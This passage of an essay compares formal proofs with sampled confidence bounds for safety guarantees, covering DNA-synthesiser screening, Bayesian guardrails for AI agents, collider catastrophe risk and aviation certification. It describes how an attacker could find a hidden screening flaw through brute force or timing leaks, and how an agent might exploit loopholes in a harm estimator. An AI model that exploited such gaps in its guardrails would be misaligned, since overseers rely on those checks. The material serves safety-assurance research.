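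The theorem covers the case where no proof exists, but not the far more common case where nobody has found one. A screening program may be flawless even though its developers can't prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could in theory be safe even if nobody writes down the proof, but people would then have to rely on it without a guarantee. How much that matters depends on how easily an adversary can find a flaw that testers missed.

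### A one-in-a-million flaw

Suppose the synthesiser compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuses any that match. A programming error makes it skip the comparison whenever the order ends in one particular ten-letter string. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible endings.

If a tester submits dangerous sequences with random endings, the failure probability p is 1 in 1,048,576. A test of 2,995 runs, which supports a limit of 10^-3 if every run is clean, would miss the flaw 99.7% of the time. A test of 2,995,731 runs, which supports a limit of 10^-6, would still miss it 5.7% of the time. The certificate would then be correct, because p is below one in a million, but an attacker who knows which ending triggers the flaw would get the dangerous sequence every time.

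The ending may not be hard to find. Anyone with a copy of the software can look for the error in the code. An attacker who can only submit orders could try the endings one by one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average, or six days at one attempt per second. If the machine's response time reveals how many letters match, the attacker can work out the ending letter by letter in at most 40 attempts.

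The tester in this example at least started from dangerous sequences. A synthesiser with no screening would pass a test made up of random orders. In an article for Asimov Press, two developers of screening tools note that the vast majority of sequences are completely harmless. If the screening list holds a million fragments of 50 letters each, a random order of 3,000 letters has about a 2 in 10^21 chance of containing one of them.

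Let f(x) be the chance that order x gets a dangerous sequence made. Random testing limits p, the average of f over the tester's orders, but an attacker picks the order with the largest f. If x makes up a share w of the test orders, then p ≤ ε implies only that f(x) ≤ ε/w. In this example, w is 1/1,048,576 and ε is 10^-6, so the limit on f(x) is about 1.05, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1.

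More runs would help in this case, because any ending that switches off the comparison makes p at least 1/1,048,576. About 3.14 million clean runs therefore give 95% confidence that no such ending exists. But if the machine always treats the same order the same way, trying each ending once takes a third as many runs and leaves no doubt. With a trigger of 50 letters there are about 10^30 endings, so neither method is feasible. A proof that every order goes through the comparison would still cover every ending.

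An attacker who could not read the code and got no partial feedback would face the same 10^30 endings. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore go too far if they mean that an adversary will find every gap. But a developer who needs the gap to stay hidden is relying on secrecy, and the confidence level does not measure how good that secrecy is.

### The exchange under Dickson's post

Dickson (2024), in the LessWrong post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubted that such proofs would be available at all. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and any model of the physical world is approximate. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,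 the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson also argued that an estimate that a synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen only 30% of the time, or even 1%, is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. He wrote that most advocates were promising failure rates of effectively 0%.

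In the comments, Agustín Martínez Suné called this description unfair to the guaranteed-safe AI paper. He wrote that the paper's specification may involve probabilities, and that the approach depends on a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. He added that the verifier may fall anywhere on a spectrum, and that a procedure that computes the bound with known convergence rates would count. He thought the ambitious goal was useful for judging current methods even if its strongest version proves impossible.

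The paper's own synthesiser example supports him. Dalrymple and colleagues ask there that the risk of harmful applications stay below a conservatively specified bound.

Dickson replied that the results people really want would need certainty at or very near 100%, because one failure could be disastrous and adversaries will look for it. He noted that Tegmark and Omohundro hardly mention probability before their closing list of research problems. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need nearly as much modelling as one with close to 100%, since both require detailed simulations of the AI system and the physical world. He invited counterexamples to both claims. He guessed that the weaker levels of the framework would look much like existing safety methods, but allowed that they might produce something unexpected.

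His point about modelling is a good one. Somebody has to build the model before anyone can prove or sample anything in it, and once it exists, raising the confidence level takes little extra work. But proofs and sampled bounds both need the model, so the work of building it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that he wanted something much simpler than a theory of which DNA is harmful. The synthesiser would make only sequences that a governing body had cryptographically signed as safe, and its secure hardware would delete its keys if it detected tampering. He wrote that the machine should refuse when nobody can tell what is safe. Another commenter called the whole-body simulation a straw man, arguing that the proposals address a narrower question, such as whether a synthesiser can make certain known pathogens.

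Other commenters defended parts of Dickson's case. One accepted that a program might carry a proof of its own security but saw no way to prove that it could never harm another system, because the proof would have to cover every way of causing harm. This commenter thought biology would be harder still. Another pointed out that the rules for building bridges assume an engineer who wants the bridge to stand, and that a saboteur could follow them all and still build one that falls.

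A commenter who knew chip design reported that engineers prove small parts of a chip correct and test the rest with random simulations. Proving double-precision division correct took one team 7.5 hours of computing. Omohundro agreed that testing can give real probabilistic bounds when real use resembles the tests, but said that statistical correctness doesn't matter to an adversary looking for the rare case that fails. He wrote in another reply that nobody can prevent physical failures in general, but that engineers can aim to bound their probability accurately. Omohundro, one of the strongest advocates of proof, thus accepts some probability of failure if the bound on it is reliable.

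### A small chance or a doubtful bound

Dickson's 1% failure rate and his 50% guarantee are different kinds of uncertainty, and the synthesiser can have either without the other. The failure rate can be part of the specification, and a proof can establish exactly whether the system meets it. The 50% describes how much to trust the bound itself.

| What the specification allows | Bound certain in the model | Bound with an error rate |
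|---|---|---|
| No failures | A proof that every order goes through the comparison | 3.14 million clean runs with random endings: 95% confidence that no ending switches the comparison off |
| A small chance of failure | A proof that one guess at a secret 128-bit code succeeds with probability 2^-128 | 2,995 clean runs: 95% confidence that at most one random dangerous order in 1,000 gets through |

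The code in the table could protect a machine like the one Omohundro describes. An attacker can always guess, so no proof can reduce the attacker's chance of success to zero. But a billion billion guesses at a random 128-bit code have only about a 3 in 10^21 chance of success. If nothing about the code leaks, no strategy improves those odds, because the attacker does not control the random choice. The ten-letter flaw is far more dangerous because the attacker chooses the ending.

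Random inspection may be the kind of counterexample Dickson asked for. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether each order goes to a human reviewer, who recognises any piece of a dangerous genome. An attacker who has to split the genome across ten orders has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all through, and each failed attempt may lead to an arrest. The guarantee is useful and easy to prove, even though the machine stops any single dangerous order only half the time.

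### Why some proponents accept probabilities

The world that the model describes involves chance, because DNA synthesis sometimes inserts a wrong letter. Even with a perfect screener, there is a tiny chance that a harmless order comes out as something on the list. A specification that required zero risk would rule out every synthesiser.

Knowledge of the world is uncertain too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on the state of human cells, which researchers have to infer from data. The guarantee may therefore hold relative to a distribution over world models instead of a single one. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept estimated bounds where nobody can find a proof.

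Other industries already work with limits on risk. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, and fault trees, which combine the failure rates of components. If two independent screeners each miss one dangerous order in 1,000, both miss the same order one time in a million. This calculation no longer holds if an attacker looks for a sequence that both screeners miss.

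Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list proofs that undesirable outcomes have "probabilities below specified limits" among their research goals. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks "quantitative safety bounds at least", as the law does for drugs. Drug regulators rely heavily on clinical trials, which are sampled evidence. But a disease is not an adversary searching for loopholes in the trial, so the comparison supports sampling only where nobody is trying to get around the result.

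### A bound from cautious theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derived a risk bound for the case where nobody knows which world model is right. A guardrail rejects any action the AI system proposes if the bound on harm is too high. The system keeps a list of theories about the world, each assigning a probability of harm to the action. Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data. After data arrive, the theory's posterior, its updated probability, is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to the data.

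Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A vote might overrule that member. The most pessimistic member's estimate would always be a safe limit, but relying on it would let a member with an implausible theory veto everything. They therefore use the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible.

Their main result concerns the set containing every theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times, so the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to an action is an upper limit on the true one.

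The proof uses a supermartingale, as the certificate for the 100-step agent did. Here the supermartingale is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, and its average never rises. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it doesn't, the true theory's posterior stays above δ times its prior, and so above α. Combined posteriors cannot exceed 1, so the theory stays in the set.

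Suppose the synthesiser's guardrail has three theories about a new sequence and rejects any order with a risk above 0.02.

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.0001 |
| Slightly toxic | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.9 |

The posterior-weighted average risk is about 0.005, so a guardrail that used it would approve the order. To cover the dangerous theory with δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005. All three theories then stay in the set, the bound is 0.9, and the guardrail rejects the order. With α = 0.01, the dangerous theory drops out, the bound falls to 0.01, and the guardrail would approve an order whose risk could be 90 times the bound.

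The result depends on the true theory being on the list with a prior above zero. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on that prior, and nobody knows which theory is true. A second result, for independent observations from one fixed distribution, has no δ. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives a valid upper limit, but the result does not specify how much data is enough.

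A sampled confidence bound needs no prior, but it needs independent runs and test orders that resemble real ones. The main result of Bengio and colleagues allows observations to depend on one another, and it covers all actions at once, including any an attacker chooses. It also concerns the process that generates the real data, whereas a simulated campaign takes its world model as given. Both bounds have an error rate, which in the Bayesian case is δ, the fraction of possible data histories in which the true theory drops out of the set.

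Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game over 10,000 episodes. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the episode. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories, and a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. Even in this tiny game, with α as close to 0 as the guarantee requires, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, and deaths were frequent. At middling values, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that truly had a 50% chance of harm.

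Exact posteriors are intractable for realistic problems, so Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate them. They ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator. The theorem covers every action an attacker could choose, but not the network's estimation errors.

### Worst case for the attacker, sampling for the rest

A compromise would be to use proof for the parts of the system an attacker can influence and sampling for the parts left to chance. For the synthesiser, a proof would establish that no order reaches the chemistry without passing the comparison. Random runs would then estimate how often the chemistry turns a permitted order into a listed sequence. If the proof holds and the comparison has no gaps, the sampled limit applies to the whole machine.

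The risk limit has to cover a series of orders, because attackers can try again. If each order has a one in a million chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one of a million orders succeeds is 63%. If the machine accepts at most 100 orders from each customer, the total risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 per customer.

Where nobody can prove anything about the attacker's choices, a tester could sample each choice separately and divide δ among them. Suppose the machine's response to each of the 1,048,576 endings is partly random. To show with 95% overall confidence that the failure probability is at most 10^-3 for every ending, the tester needs 16,851 runs per ending without a failure. That is less than six times the usual 2,995. The total is about 17.7 billion runs, which would take 560 years of processor time at one second per run. Many machines working in parallel could do this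 for ten-letter endings, but not for fifty-letter ones.

The compromise also requires that the attacker cannot influence the part left to chance. In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro gave the counterexample of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until nearby bits flip. A tester who measured how often bits flip in ordinary use would find a low rate, but an attacker could raise it at will. A synthesiser could fail in the same way if someone tampered with its chemicals or memory. Tegmark and Omohundro list formal models of tamper detection as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the sampled part of the guarantee holds only if nobody interferes with the machine.

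## Particle colliders: what a confidence level says about a one-off catastrophe

Even where nobody interferes, a 95% bound is hard to interpret for a disaster that can happen only once. Physicists ran into this problem around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Some people feared that the machine might destroy the Earth, and nobody could settle the question with repeated trials.

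### Bounds on the risk of destroying the Earth

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered whether a collision might form a black hole, tip empty space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light, or make a strangelet. A strangelet is a lump of matter rich in strange quarks that could convert the nuclei it touched into more of the same. They argued mainly from theory. A dangerous strangelet would need strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, those lumps to carry negative charge, and the collisions to produce one. They considered all four unlikely.

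The argument for RHIC's safety also used evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe. About 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached the Earth, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. On that evidence, the chance that RHIC's collisions would tip space into another state is at most about 2 × 10^-36, or 2 × 10^-26 after allowing for the rarity of gold in cosmic rays.

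The risk from strangelets was harder to bound. The Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei, but a strangelet made there would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, while one made at RHIC could be almost at rest. The bound therefore depends on assumptions about particles that nobody has seen. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that the Brookhaven figures for a ten-year run range from 2 × 10^-11 to 10^-5. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers said that even weaker bounds, of 10^-4 and 2 × 10^-5, left "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent objected, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

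Kent's main argument converts a bound on the risk into expected deaths. A second group of physicists (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz) had put the risk below 2 × 10^-8 over ten years. With six billion people on Earth, a risk at that limit amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought it clear that no government would authorise an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The same group had claimed that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Over that time, which is 50 million ten-year periods, a risk at the limit would mean a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

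Kent stressed that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. He derived his standard from British policy on nuclear waste, which does not accept a risk above 10^-6 per year of killing about five people. Scaling that limit to the world's population gives about 10^-15 per year. A sampled bound of 10^-15 at 95% confidence would take 3 × 10^15 runs without a failure, or 95 million years of processor time at one second a run.

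Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that catastrophes are rare, because people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often planets are destroyed. They used the Earth's age instead. If catastrophes struck often, they argued, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Only 5% of observers would be on a planet that formed so late if catastrophes struck every 2.5 billion years on average, 1% if they struck every 1.6 billion years, and 0.1% if they struck every 1.1 billion years. They therefore gave an upper limit of one catastrophe per billion years at 99.9% confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% weakened their limit by a factor of only 2.3, the same as for a record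 of clean runs.

They then used the Brookhaven review to argue that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, which gave a limit of 10^-12 per year for accelerators.

Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that Earth's formation date gives no evidence about most of these risks. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so a planet that forms late has the same chance as an early one of lasting long enough for observers to evolve. This objection does not hold for a change in the state of space, because planets would never form in a region that had changed. Tegmark and Bostrom had taken their numerical limit from that case. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. On the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of 10, not 1,000, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions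 being right was small compared with 10^-12. The 99.9% confidence level allowed for an unlucky formation date but not for an error in the reasoning.

### What the 95% refers to

On the frequentist reading, the 95% means that the method gives a correct limit in 95% of repeated uses. The limit from this campaign is either correct or incorrect, and frequentists assign no probability to that. Tegmark and Bostrom's 99.9% is also a confidence level, so it does not mean that the Earth has a 99.9% chance of being safe.

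A limit set at 95% confidence can be wrong for most of the systems that pass the test. Suppose developers submit 1,000 AI systems, of which 990 have a failure probability just above 0.01 and ten never fail. Each must complete 299 runs without a failure, which supports a limit of 0.01 at 95% confidence. About 49 of the bad systems pass by luck, along with the ten good ones. The test lets through only 5% of the bad systems, as designed, but 83% of the systems that pass exceed the limit.

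The frequentist reading also assumes that someone would notice a failed campaign. If a catastrophe had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be left to notice it, so the Earth's clean record proves little. Simulation avoids this problem because the tester survives a simulated disaster.

Anyone who wants to give a probability that this particular system is safe needs a Bayesian reading and therefore a prior for p. The simplest prior is uniform and treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, so Bayes' rule gives an updated density of (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next use fails is the average of p under this density:

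∫ p · (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

With a uniform prior on the failure probability p, 299 clean runs leave a 1 in 301 chance that the next run fails. The probability that p exceeds 0.01 is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. For someone with that prior, "95% confident" that p is at most 0.01 therefore means approximately a 95% probability.

Hardly anybody should have a uniform prior on the failure probability p. Before any testing, it gives the next use a 50% chance of failure and only a one in a million chance that p is below one in a million. A physicist who thinks RHIC's risk is exactly zero and a regulator who knows that 990 of every 1,000 systems are bad have very different priors, so the same 299 clean runs lead them to different conclusions.

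| Belief before the test | Probability after 299 clean runs that p exceeds 0.01 | Chance that the next use fails |
|---|---|---|
| 99% that p is just above 0.01, 1% that p is 0 | 83% | 1 in 120 |
| All values of p equally likely | 4.9% | 1 in 301 |
| 90% that p is 0, otherwise all values equally likely | 0.002% | 1 in 813,000 |

Reliability engineers who cannot agree on a prior sometimes use the worst one consistent with what they are prepared to claim. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation for such collections of priors. The worst prior depends on the question. Suppose a tester will claim only a 90% chance that p, the probability of failure per use, is 0. After 299 runs without failure, the probability that p exceeds 0.01 is highest if the other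 10% sits just above 0.01. That prior gives a 1 in 18,000 chance that the next use fails, but placing the 10% near 0.0035 instead gives a 1 in 7,600 chance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always errs towards unjustified optimism.

### Counting the test and the use together

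Another reading of the confidence level needs no prior, because it applies to the whole plan before testing begins. If the tester releases a system for one use only after n clean runs, the chance of harm is p(1 − p)^n, as in the argument for placing sampling at level 9. This chance stays low when n is large, because a system with a large p will probably fail the test and one with a small p will probably not fail in use. With 1,000 runs, the chance of harm is about 0.04 in 100,000 for p = 0.01, 37 in 100,000 for p = 0.001 and 9 in 100,000 for p = 0.0001.

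The derivative, (1 − p)^(n − 1) · (1 − (n + 1)p), is zero at the worst value, p = 1/(n + 1), where the chance of harm is

(1/(n + 1)) · (n/(n + 1))^n = (1/n) · (1 − 1/(n + 1))^(n + 1).

Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the last factor is at most 1/e. The probability that the plan ends in harm is therefore below 1/(en), or about 0.37/n, whatever p is.

Bishop and Bloomfield gave this bound in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* for software that runs continuously, where engineers fix each fault when it first causes a failure. With N faults, the bound is N times as large. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) proved it for separate tests.

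This reading suits a one-off catastrophe best because it gives a real probability for a plan carried out once, but it stops applying when the test result comes in. The risks also add up across developers. If a hundred each follow the plan, the chance that at least one causes harm can approach 37/n.

Most systems will be used more than once. Let m be the number of planned uses and write q for 1 − p. The plan now ends in harm with probability q^n · (1 − q^m), which is largest when q^m = n/(n + m). The maximum is

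(m/(n + m)) · (n/(n + m))^(n/m).

If the test is as long as the planned use, then m = n and the maximum is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. The worst system has an even chance of passing the test and, if it passes, an even chance of failing in use. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, reached the same result, stated as a 75% chance of survival. They compared it with a result by Littlewood and Strigini, who used a uniform prior over failure rates and found a 50% chance of survival. The 50% applies to a system that has already passed the test, whereas the 75% also counts the cases in which the system failed it.

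| Planned uses as a multiple of test runs | Highest chance that the plan ends in harm | Chance of harm after passing, with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 9% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 91% |

Keeping the plan's risk to one in a million takes about 370,000 test runs for every planned use. For an AI system that will act a million times, that is 370 billion runs, or nearly 12,000 years of processor time at one second per run.

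These figures also rest on the assumption that use resembles testing. Bishop gives the example of a program with two branches of equal length, one of which ran in only 1% of the tests. If users then run the two branches equally often, the bound on the failure probability rises 17-fold. If the tests had also been split evenly, no change in usage would have raised the bound, assuming, as Bishop does, that a fault is equally likely in any line of code.

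### When the safety argument is wrong

Kent's earlier paper on the Brookhaven figures, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already called even a one in a million chance of error in the argument far from negligible when the whole Earth is at stake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report can only give P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The overall probability is

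P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the report claims a risk of 10^-9. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

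Ord and colleagues think that a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in 1–2% of cases, even though lives are at stake. The argument of Dar, De Rújula and Heinz has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to 0.3%, far above their bound of 2 × 10^-8. Models can also be wrong, as in 1954, when the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

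P(X | not A) is much harder to estimate, and the conclusion depends on it just as heavily. In an example for the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues allow 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was. But Jaffe and colleagues had fairly pointed out, in the case of RHIC, that a loophole in an empirical bound does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. If the danger needs physics that nobody has observed, P(X | not A) could be far smaller than 1 in 1,000. That defence is weaker for a powerful AI system, which needs a guarantee precisely because people already have reason to think it could do harm.

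No safety argument is certain, but Ord and colleagues argue that the formula need not forbid everything, because a second, independent argument reduces the risk from flaws. The LHC analysis by Giddings and Mangano had three layers. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate. Second, if they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left charged ones in the Earth without harming it. Third, if both of those layers failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see.

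Mangano later said in a talk that the probability was below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Accepting that number as the overall risk requires believing that P(X | not A) P(not A) is also below 10^-40, and the track record of human reasoning does not justify that much trust.

### The same flaw under a proof and a sample

The formula applies directly to world models. Suppose an AI system will be used once, again with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world model is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possible flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, whichever verifier the developer uses. With a sampled bound, if the model is right, the chance that the system passes all n sampled tests and then causes a catastrophe in use is at most 0.37/n.

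| Evidence inside the world model | Highest risk if the model is right | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean runs | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.2 × 10^-4 |
| 3 million clean runs | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 1.1 × 10^-6 |
| 3 billion clean runs | 1.2 × 10^-10 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| Proof that p is at most 10^-9 | 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| Proof that p is 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |

The two sources of risk are equal at about 370,000 runs, which take four days at one second each. Beyond that, the developer gains more by improving the model than by running more simulations or replacing them with a proof. For a million uses, or against an attacker who picks the inputs, a proof is still worth far more than it appears from the table.

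Using the error rate δ as P(not A) in the formula would be a mistake, because a 95% limit that is wrong is usually wrong by only a little. For example, three billion clean runs give 95% confidence that p is at most 10^-9, and the same runs give 99.9999999% confidence that it is at most 7 × 10^-9. If the model is wrong, no such second limit holds, and the real risk could be anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues make their own adjustment for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Here ε is the model's error rate per step, and n counts steps, not test runs. The adjustment counts every model error as a catastrophe, which amounts to setting P(X | not A) to 1.

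The 100-step agent had a calculated risk of 0.00995 against a limit of 0.01. If the model is wrong at one step in 10,000, the chance of at least one model error in 100 steps is about 0.01, and the total risk could be nearly 0.02. To keep the agent within its limit, the model must be wrong at no more than about one step in two million.

Dalrymple and colleagues say there is "reason to believe" ε but do not explain where it comes from. Someone could measure it by comparing the model with reality, and about six million real steps without a discrepancy would support an ε of one in two million at 95% confidence. Everything the proof claims about the real world would then rest on a sampled confidence bound. If nobody measures ε, it is an expert's opinion, and those claims are no more reliable than that opinion.

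### Bugs in verified software

Software with machine-checked proofs offers some evidence of how often such assumptions fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Many were serious, crashing servers, returning wrong results or invalidating the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to provide.

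Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a software-safety mailing list, quotes the researchers' finding that the bugs were where verified code met everything else, in the specifications, the layer connecting the code to the operating system, and the verification tools. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols themselves and found none. MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification may be too weak, for example by leaving open whether the system may carry out the same request twice.

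The proofs seem to have removed the errors they covered, and the remaining bugs came from the developers' assumptions. Three research systems are a small sample, and not every bug would undo a safety claim. Still, 16 bugs make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic for software of this kind, and an AI system's world model has to describe much more than a network and an operating system.

Testing could find these bugs because a test runs the whole program, including the parts that nobody has modelled. Simulation inside a world model keeps only some of this advantage, because it can run the AI system's actual code but the surroundings come from the model.

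A proof and a simulation campaign that use the same world model are therefore not independent arguments in Ord and colleagues' sense. Comparing them can expose calculation errors in either, but both fail if the model is wrong. If two separately built models each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both would be wrong only one time in a million, and the risk from model error would fall from 10^-6 to 10^-9. Independence is hard to establish, however. Kent noted that even RHIC's theoretical and empirical arguments were not independent, because the physicists needed theory to derive a bound from the Moon's survival.

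## Flight-control software: the limit of one failure in a billion hours

Aircraft certification also relies mainly on independence. US and European rules for large aircraft require that any catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains that such a failure is not expected to happen during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type, and that its average probability is about 10^-9 per flight hour or less. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same terms in its guidance, and a summary of that guidance by the training company Sassofia (2024) gives the same upper limit.

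### Where the number came from

The limit of 10^-9 per hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All the systems of a new aircraft together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system at once, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10^-9. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the European guidance that preceded EASA's, says the hundred was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the 10^-9 limit in 1982 and has kept it since.

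The limit is thus a share of a tolerable accident rate, and regulators did not derive it from what engineers can demonstrate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, in which a failure at the limit has about a 10% chance of happening at least once. That chance implies roughly 10^8 flight hours, so if all hundred failures were exactly as likely as their limits allow, the fleet would expect ten crashes. The FAA says that the values are not accident-rate goals and that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

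The FAA also generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a calculated probability of 10^-9 per hour does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Hardware designers reach a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant components. Suppose a flight computer has two channels, either of which can fly the aircraft, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is 10^-10. Testing can support the rate for one channel, because 300,000 hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10^-5 per hour, and a hundred units can complete those hours in about four months. Sampled bounds on the components are therefore used to calculate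 a failure rate for the whole system. The calculation depends on independence, so the FAA asks for separate studies of fires, shared power supplies, maintenance mistakes and anything else that could disable both channels. Failures that the designer cannot show to be independent count as a single failure.

### A million years of testing

Software faults are present from the first day rather than developing through wear, and each causes a failure when the right input arrives. Because the inputs come from weather, pilots and sensors, the failures look random from outside, and a tester can try to measure their rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long that would take.

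They considered a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It fails on average once in 10^10 hours, a tenth of the rate the FAA's limit allows. The middle column below gives the expected wait for the first failure when a tester runs several copies at once. The right-hand column applies the zero-failure rule to the FAA's limit.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure at 10^-10 per hour | Failure-free test for 95% confidence in 10^-9 per hour |
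|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies. They also noted that stopping at the first failure gives the shortest test but leaves a very large chance of misjudging the system.

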